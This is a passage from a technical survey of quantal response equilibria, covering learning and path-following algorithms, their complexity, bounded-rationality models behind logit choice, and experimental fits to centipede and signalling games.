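Other measures of influence can do better or worse than Euclidean distances. Dobrushin's criterion, from statistical physics, adds up how strongly each player can affect each other player, ignoring sign. Wang constructs games with many players whose influences partly cancel, where Euclidean distances prove uniqueness and Dobrushin's criterion fails. If the players can be ordered so that each affects only later ones, Dobrushin's criterion proves uniqueness at any temperature, while the Euclidean condition can fail.

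### Independent learning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, prove convergence for any number of players and any payoffs between 0 and 1, provided that the temperature is high enough. In their algorithm, each player needs to know only the current expected payoff r(a) of each of their own actions, and updates by

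p_new(a) ∝ p(a)^(1−ητ) exp(ηr(a)).

The update resembles magnetic mirror descent for a table game, except that all players move at once and the game may not be zero-sum.

Let S be the total number of actions, added up over all the players. If τ > 2S and the step size η is at most 1/τ, each step multiplies a bound on the regularised gap by

1 − η(τ − 2S),

so the players converge to a QRE at a linear rate. The required temperature is very high. In the coordination game it is 8, sixteen times the true threshold for uniqueness. In a game with three players who have 3, 4 and 5 actions, it is 24, and even an action that earns 1 more than another is then only 4% more likely. The theorem therefore covers only players who almost ignore their payoffs.

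Much lower temperatures can work in practice. Sun and colleagues generated a random game whose players had 3, 4 and 5 actions. The players converged at a linear rate at τ ≈ 0.1 but failed to converge with little or no entropy regularisation. The experiment's stated step-size formula gives a negative value at τ = 0.1, so the experiment must have used a different step size. In a second experiment, five players sat in a ring and each played a random zero-sum game with each neighbour. They converged with fairly low exploitability at a moderate temperature, and to a more exploitable QRE at a higher one.

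### Potential games

A potential game has a single function Φ, shared by all players, such that whenever one player changes strategy alone, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The simplest potential games are those in which all players receive the same payoff, such as the coordination game, and there Φ equals the common payoff.

Adding τ times every player's entropy to Φ gives a regularised potential, and the QREs are the points where its slope is zero. In the coordination game at τ = 0.25, the regularised potential has maxima of 1.010 at the two outer QREs and a saddle point of 0.847 at the middle QRE. The players are in effect all increasing the same function, so they cannot cycle as they can in matching pennies, as long as their steps are small enough.

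Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, analyse the same update as Sun and colleagues. With *N* players, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a potential between 0 and Φ_max, they prove that the regularised potential never falls if

η ≤ 1/(2(min(√*N*, 2Φ_max) + τ)).

The potential cannot rise forever, so the strategies must eventually change very little from one step to the next. For the largest amount that any one player could gain in the regularised game to average at most ε over the steps, the players need a number of steps of order

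min(√*N*, Φ_max) × Φ_max/(τ²ε²).

This holds at any fixed τ > 0 that is not too large, whether or not the QRE is unique. Choosing τ in proportion to ε gives an approximate Nash equilibrium in about 1/ε⁴ steps. Earlier policy-gradient methods needed only about 1/ε² steps, but their bounds also grew in proportion to the numbers of players and actions. Cen and colleagues' bound grows only logarithmically with the number of actions, and it does not grow with the number of players if all players share the same payoff.

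The weak dependence on the number of actions matters for game trees because a tree's reduced plans can serve as the actions. If the players start with uniform probabilities over their plans, the soft-value recursion can carry out each step without listing the plans, and the guarantee applies to the reduced-normal-form QRE of any tree that is a potential game.

The guarantee does not cover which QRE the players approach. In the coordination game, uniform play makes both actions equally good, so players who start there stay at this middle QRE. They match half of the time, even at temperatures where the outer QREs would give them almost twice the payoff.

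### Following a path from uniform play

Path-following methods work for any number of players and any payoffs. They start from uniform play, the only QRE at infinite temperature, and follow the curve of QREs from there towards a Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls.

If matching on the first action in the coordination game pays 1.1 instead of 1, both players on the curve from uniform play choose that action with probability 0.526 at τ = 1, 0.786 at τ = 0.5 and 0.986 at τ = 0.25. The probability approaches 1 as τ approaches 0. Two more QREs appear when τ falls to about 0.44, but they lie on a separate curve, so a program that follows the curve from uniform play does not reach them. In the original game, the curve stays at 50–50 and three branches meet at τ = 1/2. A tiny random change to the equations almost always removes such crossings.

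A program usually follows the curve with a predictor-corrector method. It takes a short step along the curve's current direction, then uses Newton's method to get back onto the curve. The curve can turn back toward higher temperatures, so the program may have to raise the temperature for a while before lowering it again.

Theodore Turocy's method, which *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* describes, follows the AQRE in this way. Its unknowns are the logarithms v(a) of the move probabilities. At each information set, for a chosen reference move a₀ and every other move a, the AQRE condition becomes

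v(a₀) − v(a) = (u(a₀) − u(a))/τ,

and the values exp(v(a)) must add up to one. The logarithms are important at low temperatures. If one move is worse than another by 1, its probability at τ = 0.001 is about exp(−1000), which a computer would normally round to zero, while its logarithm is simply −1000. The program also needs the ratios of such tiny probabilities to calculate players' beliefs at information sets that they almost never reach. Gambit, the program that Sokota and colleagues used to check their algorithms, includes a version of this method.

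The logarithms of vanishing probabilities go to minus infinity, so the curve runs off to infinity in these variables. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, use an entropy-barrier method that keeps the variables bounded. They let a number t fall from 1 to 0 and give payoffs the weight 1 − t and relative entropy the weight t. Both terms contain the probability of reaching the information set, which cancels, so that

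p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp((1 − t)u(a)/t).

This is the AQRE rule at temperature t/(1 − t), except that the curve can start from any strategy p₀ that gives every move positive probability, and players respond to slightly perturbed strategies. Writing each probability as exp(1 − 1/w) keeps the new variable w between 0 and 1.

Cao and Dang compared the methods on two small games that each have one sequential equilibrium. In the first game's equilibrium, one move has probability 2/7, or about 0.285714. Gambit gave 0.284830 and the entropy-barrier method gave 0.285710. The difference may partly reflect where each program stopped, since a QRE at any positive temperature usually differs from the final equilibrium.

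Hou and colleagues follow a version of the reduced-normal-form QRE with forced mistakes, and use the sequence-form equivalence to avoid listing the plans. They tested two ways of writing the entropy term and compared both with a program that works on the full table of reduced plans. The table below gives results from both groups. Their computers and random games differed, so only times from the same group are comparable.

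| Method | Random games | Typical time per game | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of plans (Hou and colleagues) | 3 players, up to 5 moves deep, 2 actions | 340 seconds | 5% |
| Sequence form, dilated entropy (Hou and colleagues) | 3 players, up to 5 moves deep, 2 actions | 8 seconds | 5% |
| Sequence form, dilated entropy (Hou and colleagues) | 3 players, up to 8 moves deep, 2 actions | 1,753 seconds | 45% |
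| Sequence form, dilated entropy (Hou and colleagues) | 4 players, up to 50 moves deep, 2 actions | 591 seconds | 25% |
| Entropy barrier, faster version (Cao and Dang) | 2 players with 43 and 85 information sets, 2 actions | 681 seconds | Not reported |
| Entropy barrier, faster version (Cao and Dang) | 7 players with 16 information sets in total | 2,226 seconds | Not reported |

Hou and colleagues report median times, while Cao and Dang report averages. A run failed if it reached a time or step limit. The program could handle 50 moves in the four-player trees because they had a different shape.

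In the smallest games, the table-based program had slightly fewer unknowns than the sequence-form programs but took about 40 times as long, and it failed on all 20 games of every larger size. The number of unknowns therefore does not explain the whole difference. The two ways of writing the entropy term define the same curve, yet at a depth of 8 one failed in 45% of the games and the other in 95%. Path-following finds equilibria that the zero-sum algorithms cannot, but only in game trees far smaller than those of the poker games that the zero-sum algorithms solve.

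### Why no fast general method is likely

The curve from uniform play can be extremely long. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved that finding the endpoint of a widely used kind of path is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no time limit. Cao and Dang say that this result extends to their own method and to Turocy's. The result is about finding the equilibrium at the end of the path, so finding another might be easier.

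Finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium can be PPAD-hard in two-player games whose payoffs do not sum to zero. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. At a logit QRE with temperature τ, a player with *n* options can gain at most τ log *n* by deviating in the original game, so a fast algorithm for QREs at very low temperatures would also find approximate Nash equilibria quickly. This argument does not apply at temperatures high enough for the logit response to be a contraction, because applying the response repeatedly then finds the QRE quickly.

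*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (David Milec and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which one player is perfectly rational and only the other responds noisily. It proves that finding an equilibrium between these two players is computationally hard, and so is finding the best strategy for the rational player to commit to in advance. In a logit QRE both players are noisy, so these results do not directly settle how hard a logit QRE is to compute.

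### Adding risk aversion

*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Eric Mazumdar, Kishan Panaganti and Laixi Shi, 2024) shows that an equilibrium can become easy to compute if players are risk-averse as well as noisy. Whether this guarantee applies depends on how risk-averse and how noisy the players are, not on the game's payoffs.

In one version of this idea, Player 1 worries that the opponent might play some strategy p instead of the expected strategy y, and chooses x to maximise

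min_p [xᵀAp + (1/θ) Σ_j y_j log(y_j/p_j)] + τH(x).

The sum penalises strategies far from y, so they concern Player 1 less. As θ goes to zero, the penalty forces p = y, which gives the ordinary QRE. As θ grows, Player 1 prepares for increasingly bad cases. Player 2 reasons the same way.

It is as if each player faced an imaginary adversary who chooses p. The player and the adversary have opposite interests, so their payoff terms cancel as in a zero-sum game, even if the two real players' payoffs do not sum to zero. What remains are the entropy terms and the penalties. If both players have the same θ and τ, these terms guarantee a single equilibrium whenever

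θτ > 1/4.

In the coordination game at τ = 0.25, any θ above 1 therefore removes the two outer equilibria. Only the 50–50 equilibrium remains, in which the players match half the time.

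## Which models of bounded rationality lead to these equilibria?

The logit response describes at least three kinds of limited player: one who observes payoffs with random noise, one who finds it tiring to choose precisely, and one who must give up some payoff to get information. These players can be impossible to tell apart in a single decision, but they lead to different equilibria in a game tree, where the outcome depends on when the noise arises and whether the player foresees it.

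### Noise in the payoffs

In a random utility model, each option a looks as if it were worth u(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random shock, and the player picks the option that looks best. Suppose the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale τ:

Pr(ε ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−z/τ)).

To find the choice probabilities, define T(a) = exp(−(u(a) + ε(a))/τ), so that the option that looks best has the smallest T. Substituting into the Gumbel formula gives

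Pr(T(a) > t) = exp(−t exp(u(a)/τ)).

This is the distribution of the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at a constant rate of exp(u(a)/τ). The player in effect sets one alarm for each option and picks the first to ring. The chance that a particular alarm rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, so

p(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(u(b)/τ).

The alarms also explain the entropy reward, which is the average shock on the option the player picks. If the shocks are shifted to average zero, the apparent value of the best-looking option averages V = τ log Σ_b exp(u(b)/τ), the soft value. The time of the first ring is independent of which alarm rings first, so this average is the same whichever option the player picks. The shock on a chosen option a therefore averages V − u(a) = −τ log p(a), and averaging over the player's choices gives τH(p). For two options worth 1 and 0 at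 τ = 1, the shock averages 0.313 when the player picks the better option, 1.313 when the player picks the worse one, and 0.582 overall.

Other shock distributions give other choice rules. Normal shocks, for example, give the probit model. Matějka and McKay point out in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that independent shocks produce the logit formula only if they follow a Gumbel distribution, and that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why they should.

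Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that, without restrictions on the shocks, a QRE can match any behaviour in any normal-form game. Goeree and colleagues give an example with two options worth 1 and 2. The better option has no shock, and the worse one has a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 otherwise. The shocks average zero, but the player picks the worse option 90% of the time.

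They reply that applied work assumes independent shocks with the same distribution, which rules this out. With two options, a player must then choose the better one with probability above 1/2. In the game where two people insist or yield, yielding is the better choice only if the other person yields less than a quarter of the time. So in every symmetric QRE with such shocks, each person yields with probability between 1/4 and 1/2, whatever the shape of the distribution.

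### The red bus and the blue bus

Independence also causes the earlier bus problem, in which a logit traveller takes a car, a red bus or a blue bus with probability 1/3 each. Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960 against Duncan Luce's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. If the traveller is equally likely to take the car or the red bus when there is no blue bus, the axiom implies that the car and the red bus remain equally likely when a blue bus is added.

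In the random utility model, the two buses have separate shocks, so the traveller can choose the bus with the larger one. The larger of two independent Gumbel shocks exceeds a single shock by τ log 2 on average. If both buses always had the same shock, the second bus would not make going by bus more likely, and the traveller would take the car half of the time.

Nested logit covers the cases in between by letting shocks within a group be correlated. With temperature τ₁ for the choice between car and bus and τ₂ for the choice of colour, the correlation between the two buses' shocks is 1 − (τ₂/τ₁)². If τ₂ is half of τ₁, the correlation is 0.75. Luce's axiom then holds only between options in the same group.

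The repair works only if the researcher knows the groups, which Ling and colleagues assume when they extend nested logit to game trees. In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) replace groups with attributes, such as "is a bus", that different options can share. They prove that their rule covers essentially the same behaviour as random utility.

### Effort spent on precision

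A player may know the payoffs exactly and still find it hard to carry out the best choice. Suppose that a player who makes no effort picks each of *n* options with equal probability, and that achieving the probabilities p instead costs

τ(log *n* − H(p)).

Uniform choice carries no penalty, and choosing one option with certainty carries a penalty of τ log *n*. Expected payoff minus this penalty is the usual entropy objective minus the constant τ log *n*, so the best response is again logit. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, derive a penalty of this kind from axioms. They note that it adjusts the value of a decision for the number of options, unlike ordinary random utility. The player gets V − τ log *n*, so a choice between two options that are each worth 1 is also worth 1.

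Entropy is only one possible cost. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study players who maximise

Σ_a [p(a)u(a) − c(p(a))]

for any convex cost c that becomes infinitely steep at zero. They also consider a weaker version that allows options to have probability zero. At the best choice, c′(p(a)) equals u(a) plus a constant for every option that the player uses. The table compares three costs, with coefficients chosen so that all three players pick an option worth 1 over one worth 0 with the same probability. In each rule, the number m makes the probabilities add up to one.

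| Cost c(p) | Response rule | Better option, advantage of 1 | Advantage of 3 | Advantage of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p log p | p ∝ exp(u) | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.99995 |
| −0.425 log p | p = 0.425/(m − u) | 0.731 | 0.878 | 0.959 |
| 1.08p² | p = max(0, (u − m)/2.16) | 0.731 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the stakes can therefore reveal the cost function. With a logarithmic cost, the player still makes a mistake that loses 10 units of payoff about 4% of the time, while with a quadratic cost the player never makes large mistakes.

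Costly effort and noisy payoffs are harder to distinguish. For a fixed set of options with known payoffs, any random utility model with smooth enough noise has an equivalent cost function. The difference appears when options are added. Fudenberg and colleagues consider the cost −log p and a choice between options worth −1 and 3. The option worth −1 is chosen with probability 0.191. Adding an option worth 0 lowers this to 0.177, and adding another lowers it to 0.161. The second drop is larger than the first, which cannot happen with random utility. In a random utility model, a new option can only take choices from the option worth −1 in cases where that option would otherwise have been the best, and there are fewer such cases in a larger menu.

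Fudenberg and colleagues also show that caution can lead to the same choices. The player is unsure of their own tastes and imagines an opponent who gives the smallest bonuses to the options the player is most likely to choose, so the player randomises as a hedge. In the logit case, the bonus on option a is −τ log p(a), which is also the average Gumbel shock to that option when it is chosen.

### Paying for information

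In Matějka and McKay's model of rational inattention, the player does not know the payoffs v(a) but has beliefs about how likely different payoffs are. Before choosing, the player can investigate in any way, at a cost of τ times the expected fall in the entropy of those beliefs. The cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions that the player would need to ask. The best strategy chooses a with probability

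p(a) = p₀(a) exp(v(a)/τ) / Σ_b p₀(b) exp(v(b)/τ),

where p₀(a) is the probability of choosing a averaged over all the payoffs that the player thinks possible.

A player who maximises expected value minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a default p₀ chooses action a with probability proportional to p₀(a) exp(v(a)/τ), where v(a) is the action's value. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) starts from a penalty of this kind. In rational inattention, the default is not a free parameter, because it has to maximise the average of τ log Σ_a p₀(a) exp(v(a)/τ) under the player's beliefs.

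For example, suppose a safe option is worth 1/2, and a risky one is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, the default probability of the risky option is 0.284. The player picks it 52% of the time when it is worth 1 and 13% of the time when it is worth 0, while an ordinary logit player would pick it 73% and 27% of the time. If the chance that it is worth 1 falls to 0.2, the player does not investigate and always takes the safe option.

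If the player cannot tell the options apart in advance, the default is uniform and the choice rule reduces to ordinary logit. For this case, *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) matches other information costs with other cost functions c. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) constructs information costs from random utility models other than logit, including ones with correlated shocks.

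Rational inattention also avoids the bus problem. A traveller who knows in advance that the two buses are equally good treats them as one option, so adding the second does not affect the other choices. In Matějka and McKay's example, a train is worth 1/2, and each bus is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0). If the buses always have the same speed, the traveller takes the train half the time on average. If there is always exactly one fast bus, the traveller never takes the train and only investigates which bus to catch.

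A stranger prediction is that adding an option can make an existing one more popular. In the earlier example, the player never picks the risky option, which has a 0.2 chance of being worth 1. Suppose a third option is added that gains a large amount when the risky option is worth 0 and loses as much when it is worth 1. Investigating is now worthwhile, and a player who learns that the risky option is worth 1 will take it, so the average probability of choosing it rises from zero to about 0.2. No random utility model allows this. In a game, a fair test would have to hold the opponents' behaviour fixed, because the new option could change that too.

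The information model does not fit every game. In a QRE, players already know the expected payoff of each option, so they have nothing to investigate. The model makes more sense if payoffs change each time the game is played and players study the new payoffs before choosing.

### From one decision to a game tree

Suppose each player draws an independent Gumbel shock for every reduced plan before the game, adds it to the plan's expected payoff, and follows the plan with the highest total. If all players do this, the result is the reduced-normal-form QRE. This account has its own version of the red-bus/blue-bus problem, because two poker plans that differ in only one instruction for the Jack get independent shocks, just as two plans with nothing in common do.

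If a player instead draws fresh shocks at each move, the equilibrium depends on what the shocks are. Take the earlier tree where stopping pays 1 and continuing leads to a choice between 2 and 0, with τ = 1. Every version of the model gives the same probabilities at the second decision, but the versions differ in how the player values continuing:

- If the shocks are errors, continuing is worth its expected payoff. This is the AQRE.
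- If the shocks are real tastes, the player looks forward to picking whichever option turns out to be more appealing. Continuing is worth the soft value.
- If the randomness comes from limited effort, the player foresees that choosing carefully will cost 0.328, and subtracts this from the expected payoff of continuing.

| Source of the randomness | Solution | Probability of stopping, later options worth 2 and 0 | Probability of stopping, all outcomes worth 1 |
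|---|---|---|---|
| One shock per reduced plan | Reduced-normal-form QRE | 0.245 | 1/3 |
| Errors at each move | AQRE | 0.318 | 1/2 |
| Tastes at each move, foreseen | Soft values | 0.245 | 1/3 |
| Effort at each move, foreseen | Soft values minus τ log *n* | 0.393 | 1/2 |

All versions predict the same second decision, so a researcher has to look at the first to tell them apart. Fudenberg and colleagues note that one cannot infer from choices within a single menu whether a person prefers larger or smaller menus.

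Drawing one shock per reduced plan gives the same probabilities here as foreseen tastes, because the player always controls whether the game reaches the second decision. If chance or an opponent can prevent a decision from arising, fresh tastes reproduce dilated entropy only if the player counts each shock in full, however unlikely the decision is to arise. If the player enjoys a shock only when the decision arises, the result is instead the entropy reward at visited positions.

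With two players, that reward differs slightly from the min-max objective that Sokota and colleagues use, which also subtracts the opponent's entropy. The subtraction keeps the game zero-sum, but neither tastes nor effort explains it. One player can enjoy a choice without the other losing anything. Suppose Player 1 can stop or let Player 2 choose between two actions, and all outcomes are equally good. Player 1 then stops half of the time because of tastes, but two thirds of the time under the min-max objective.

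Real tastes may also last longer than one move. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) study tastes that can persist in *Dynamic Random Utility*. When tastes persist, a person's earlier choices help predict later ones by revealing tastes the person still has. If shocks are instead drawn afresh at each move, an unusual first move does not help predict the shocks at the second.

Experimenters can also use the "strategy method", in which participants write down a complete plan in advance instead of moving when their turn comes. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) points out that this turns the centipede game into a simultaneous game, so the AQRE becomes an ordinary QRE over plans and predicts different behaviour. The reduced-normal-form QRE predicts no change as long as participants choose only among reduced plans.

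### Players with wrong beliefs

All the models so far assume that players correctly predict how often others make each choice. Level-k models drop this assumption. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

In the insist-or-yield game, insisting pays 6 if the other player yields, and yielding pays 2 if the other player insists. A level-1 player expects the other to yield half the time, which makes insisting worth 3 and yielding worth 1, so this player insists. A level-2 player expects the other to insist and therefore yields. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players respond to a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-2 player who thinks that 40% of others are level 0 and 60% are level 1 expects them to yield 20% of the time. Yielding is then worth 1.6 and insisting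 1.2, so this player also yields.

A population with 61% level-1 and 39% level-2 players yields 39% of the time, just like the logit QRE at τ = 2.5. The overall frequency cannot separate the models, but other evidence can:

- In the QRE, everyone expects others to yield 39% of the time. Level-1 players expect 50% and level-2 players expect 0%.
- In the QRE, each person sometimes insists and sometimes yields. A level-k player whose level stays the same makes the same choice every time.
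- Multiplying all payoffs by ten lowers the QRE's yielding probability to 0.28 if τ stays the same. It does not change any level's best response.

These tests are less sharp if level-k players also make logit errors, as in some versions. In the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model for game trees, a player who sees an opponent's move revises their guess about the opponent's level. The model also predicts that behaviour changes when an experimenter removes redundant plans from the list. For example, a level-0 player who picks a plan at random in the stop-or-continue tree stops half of the time with full plans and a third of the time with reduced plans.

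Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis introduced M equilibrium, which relaxes QRE's assumptions about both choices and beliefs. It requires only that players choose options with higher expected payoffs more often, given their beliefs, and that these beliefs rank the options in the same order as correct beliefs would. It has no temperature parameter and predicts a range of behaviour instead of a single point. Gui and Taşkesen (2025) write in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* that M equilibrium includes every QRE but can be too permissive in some applications.

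In the insist-or-yield game, insisting is the better choice if the other person yields more than a quarter of the time. Symmetric M equilibria therefore include every yielding probability between 1/4 and 1/2, the same range as QREs with independent, identically distributed shocks. But in these M equilibria, players can believe that the other person yields with any probability above 1/4. People who yield 39% of the time while expecting others to yield 80% of the time are consistent with M equilibrium but not with QRE. Telling the two models apart in this game therefore requires measuring beliefs. If more than half of the players yielded, that would count against both models.

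### Optimism about unknown noise

Gui and Taşkesen still assume that players have correct beliefs about each other, but drop the assumption that the shocks to payoffs follow a known joint distribution. A shop that tries different prices learns how uncertain the profit is at each price, but not how profits at two prices move together, because it can charge only one price at a time. In a statistical equilibrium of optimistic beliefs, players know the distribution of each option's shock and assume that the shocks are related in whatever way maximises the average payoff of the best-looking option.

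In the most favourable pattern, high shocks to different options do not coincide, and the player picks option a exactly when its shock is in the top p(a) fraction of its distribution. If each shock follows an exponential distribution with scale τ, shifted to average zero, the average shock in that top fraction is −τ log p(a). Multiplying by p(a) and summing over the options gives τH(p), so the equilibrium is the logit QRE. Independent Gumbel shocks also lead to the logit QRE, so choice data cannot distinguish them from optimism with exponential shocks.

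Other shock distributions give different predictions. Uniform shocks produce a quadratic cost, under which players never choose sufficiently bad options. Logit would be less plausible if people never chose some options, or if adding an option changed the ratio of two others' choice probabilities. If the model allows any set of beliefs about the shocks, it can match any behaviour in which every option has positive probability. Gui and Taşkesen prove that fixing each option's shock distribution makes the model testable again.

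They also apply it to a version of the bus problem in which a train is worth 1 and each of several identical buses is worth 0.9. With logit at τ = 1, the probability of taking the train falls from 0.52 with one bus to 0.10 with ten and 0.01 with a hundred. With uniform shocks over an interval of width 1, it falls from 0.55 to 0.18 and 0.11, and never goes below 0.1 however many buses there are. Uniform shocks do not solve Debreu's original problem, however, because they still give each option a probability of 1/3 when the train and two buses are all equally good.

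## How well do these equilibria describe people in sequential games?

The agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE) correctly predicts several ways people depart from perfect play, such as cooperating early in a game and stopping later. It often gets the size of these effects wrong, and the temperature that fits best changes from game to game. Most evidence concerns the AQRE, and few experiments test the reduced-normal-form QRE.

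### Cooperation in the centipede game

In the centipede game, two players alternate, each choosing to "take" the larger share of a growing pot or "pass". Selfish players who never made mistakes would take at the first move. In 1992, McKelvey and Palfrey ran the four-move version from the earlier example and a six-move version in which the pot doubles twice more and a player can win up to $25.60. Each version was played 281 times, and people took at the first move in 7% of the shorter games and less than 1% of the longer ones.

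One explanation for passing is that some players are altruists who want the pot to grow. Another, based on the AQRE, is that even a selfish player can gain by passing now if the opponent might pass by mistake later. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* refits the 1992 data and concludes that noisy play can explain behaviour previously attributed to altruism.

Researchers usually fit AQRE by maximum likelihood, computing the equilibrium for each precision λ = 1/τ and picking the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. The take rates in the table come from *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015), which corrects the two-parameter model's estimates. λ is per dollar, and misfit is the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

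| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 | λ | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves, observed | 0.071 | 0.383 | 0.644 | 0.754 | | | | |
| AQRE | 0.246 | 0.315 | 0.683 | 0.938 | | | 1.70 | 425 |
| Two-parameter model | 0.085 | 0.314 | 0.779 | 0.937 | | | 3.31 | 403 |
| Six moves, observed | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.215 | 0.527 | 0.73 | 0.846 | | |
| AQRE | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.240 | 0.478 | 0.842 | 0.980 | 0.61 | 534 |
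| Two-parameter model | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.088 | 0.535 | 0.871 | 0.931 | 1.33 | 454 |

For move 5 of the six-move game, the erratum repeats the observed rate from move 4. The correct rate is 0.73, because 26 of the 97 pairs that reached move 5 went on to move 6.

The AQRE reproduces the rise in take rates towards the end of the game, but it predicts that about a quarter of players take at the first move, far more than actually did. A "noisy Nash" model, which mixes perfect play with coin tosses, cannot reproduce the rise. Its best fit is a coin toss at every move, with misfits of 527 and 797.

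The two-parameter model removes most of this error. In the fitted model, 4% of players in the short game and 3% in the long one pass at every move. Selfish players then have another reason to pass early, because their opponent may be one of these people. The extra parameter lowers the misfit by 22 in the short game and 80 in the long one. A reduction of about 2 would be statistically significant if all decisions were independent. They are not, because the same people played repeatedly, but the gain is still large. Noise explains much of the cooperation, and including a few unconditional cooperators improves the explanation considerably.

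### One temperature for both games?

The last four moves of the six-move game are the four-move game with all payoffs multiplied by four. The fitted τ rises from $0.59 in the four-move game to $1.64 in the six-move game, which cancels most of the increase in stakes. If τ were a fixed number of dollars, players would be much more precise in those last four moves than in the four-move game.

Goeree and colleagues therefore also try a Luce rule, which makes probabilities proportional to expected payoffs raised to the power λ, so multiplying every payoff by four does not change them. With λ = 1.16 for both games, their fitted take rates give a total misfit of about 921, compared with 959 for the logit AQRE with a separate λ for each game. These results support the AQRE idea more than they support the logit formula.

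The estimate also depends on the method. In *The missing manual*, Bland and Turocy (2024) compare the method above with an "empirical payoff" approach, which calculates each option's payoff from the opponents' observed behaviour and fits a logit response. For the four-move game, the empirical payoff approach gives a λ of about 1.3 instead of 1.70. The two estimates would agree in a large sample if the model were exactly right.

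Experience also affects how people play. Westveld and Hoff (2010) found that a model of the centipede game fit better when it let players' errors change as they repeated the game. Fitting a single λ to a whole experiment averages over this learning.

### Taking altruism out of the game

In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (1996), Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey kept the total pot fixed, so passing could not make both players better off. People still often passed at the first move, so generosity that aims to enlarge the pot cannot fully explain passing. QRE explained the data better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

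Yun Wang (2015) asked players what they expected their opponents to do. Players best-responded to these stated beliefs less often in the standard centipede game than in the constant-sum version. This suggests that the growing pot affects choices in ways that a model of purely selfish players with noise does not capture. Other centipede experiments favour level-k models, in which players underestimate each other's reasoning, even over an AQRE that includes altruists.

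### Signalling games

In a signalling game, a sender who knows their own type sends a message, and a receiver who sees only the message responds. Such games often have several sequential equilibria, which differ in what the receiver would conclude from a message that no type sends in equilibrium. Under the intuitive criterion, a standard way to choose among them, the receiver rules out any type that could not gain from sending that message under any reasonable response.

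In the AQRE, the unexpected message is instead a mistake, and the receiver's belief depends on which type makes it more often. Suppose that types A and B are equally likely and τ = 1. Type A loses 1 by sending the message, whatever the receiver does. Type B loses 3 if the receiver believes the sender is A, but would gain if the receiver believed it was B. The intuitive criterion therefore rules out A. In the AQRE, if the receiver responds as if to A, A sends the message by mistake 27% of the time and B 5% of the time. The sender is then A with probability 0.85, so the receiver is right to think A more likely.

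*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* applies the logit AQRE to experiments by Jeffrey Banks and colleagues and by Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt. The model predicts the patterns of behaviour even where its predictions conflict with the intuitive criterion. But in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, Banks, Camerer and Porter (1994) had concluded from their own data that outcomes seemed specific to each game and that senders followed no single decision rule.

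### Different presentations of the same game

In *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects* (1994), Andrew Schotter, Keith Weigelt and Charles Wilson report that people's choices depended significantly on whether they saw a decision problem as a tree or a table, although the equilibrium outcomes were the same. McKelvey and Palfrey found that the AQRE, which violates the invariance principle, matched some of these differences.

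The reduced-normal-form QRE predicts that people will play the same way in a tree as in its table of reduced plans. Bernardo García-Pola and colleagues tested this prediction in 2020 with four centipede games. In three of them, play ended earlier when people moved in turn than when they chose a reduced plan in advance, which is some evidence against the prediction.

### Players of different skill

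A standard AQRE gives everyone the same λ, so it cannot describe a player who treats a beginner differently from an expert. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, found that experienced players exploited inexperienced opponents' difficulty in reasoning backwards from the end of the game, whether they were told about the inexperience or inferred it from earlier play. A model in which players have limited foresight and are uncertain about their opponent's foresight fitted better than level-k or quantal response models.

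Rampal and Stragliotto extended the AQRE in 2023 so that players can differ in skill and may update their beliefs about each other's skill. Suppose, for example, that half of all opponents are skilled (τ = 0.2) and half are unskilled (τ = 2), and that a mistake at some choice lowers an opponent's payoff by 1. Skilled opponents then err 0.7% of the time and unskilled ones 38% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an opponent is unskilled rises from 50% to 98% after one mistake, but falls only to 39% after one correct move. After seeing a mistake, a player can therefore find it worthwhile to gamble on another.

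Ignoring differences in skill also distorts estimates from pooled data. Golman (2011), in *Quantal response equilibria with heterogeneous agents*, proves that a single player can represent a mixed population, but that this player's shocks are almost never independent and identically distributed across options, even if each real person's are.

### Care at different stages

Ling and colleagues fitted their nested-logit model, which gives each stage its own temperature, to public data from a one-player game. Four cards with values from 1 to 10 lie face down in two rows, and the player must guess which row has the larger sum. At each stage before the last, the player can guess or spend points to turn over another card. A correct guess earns 60 points and a wrong one loses 50.

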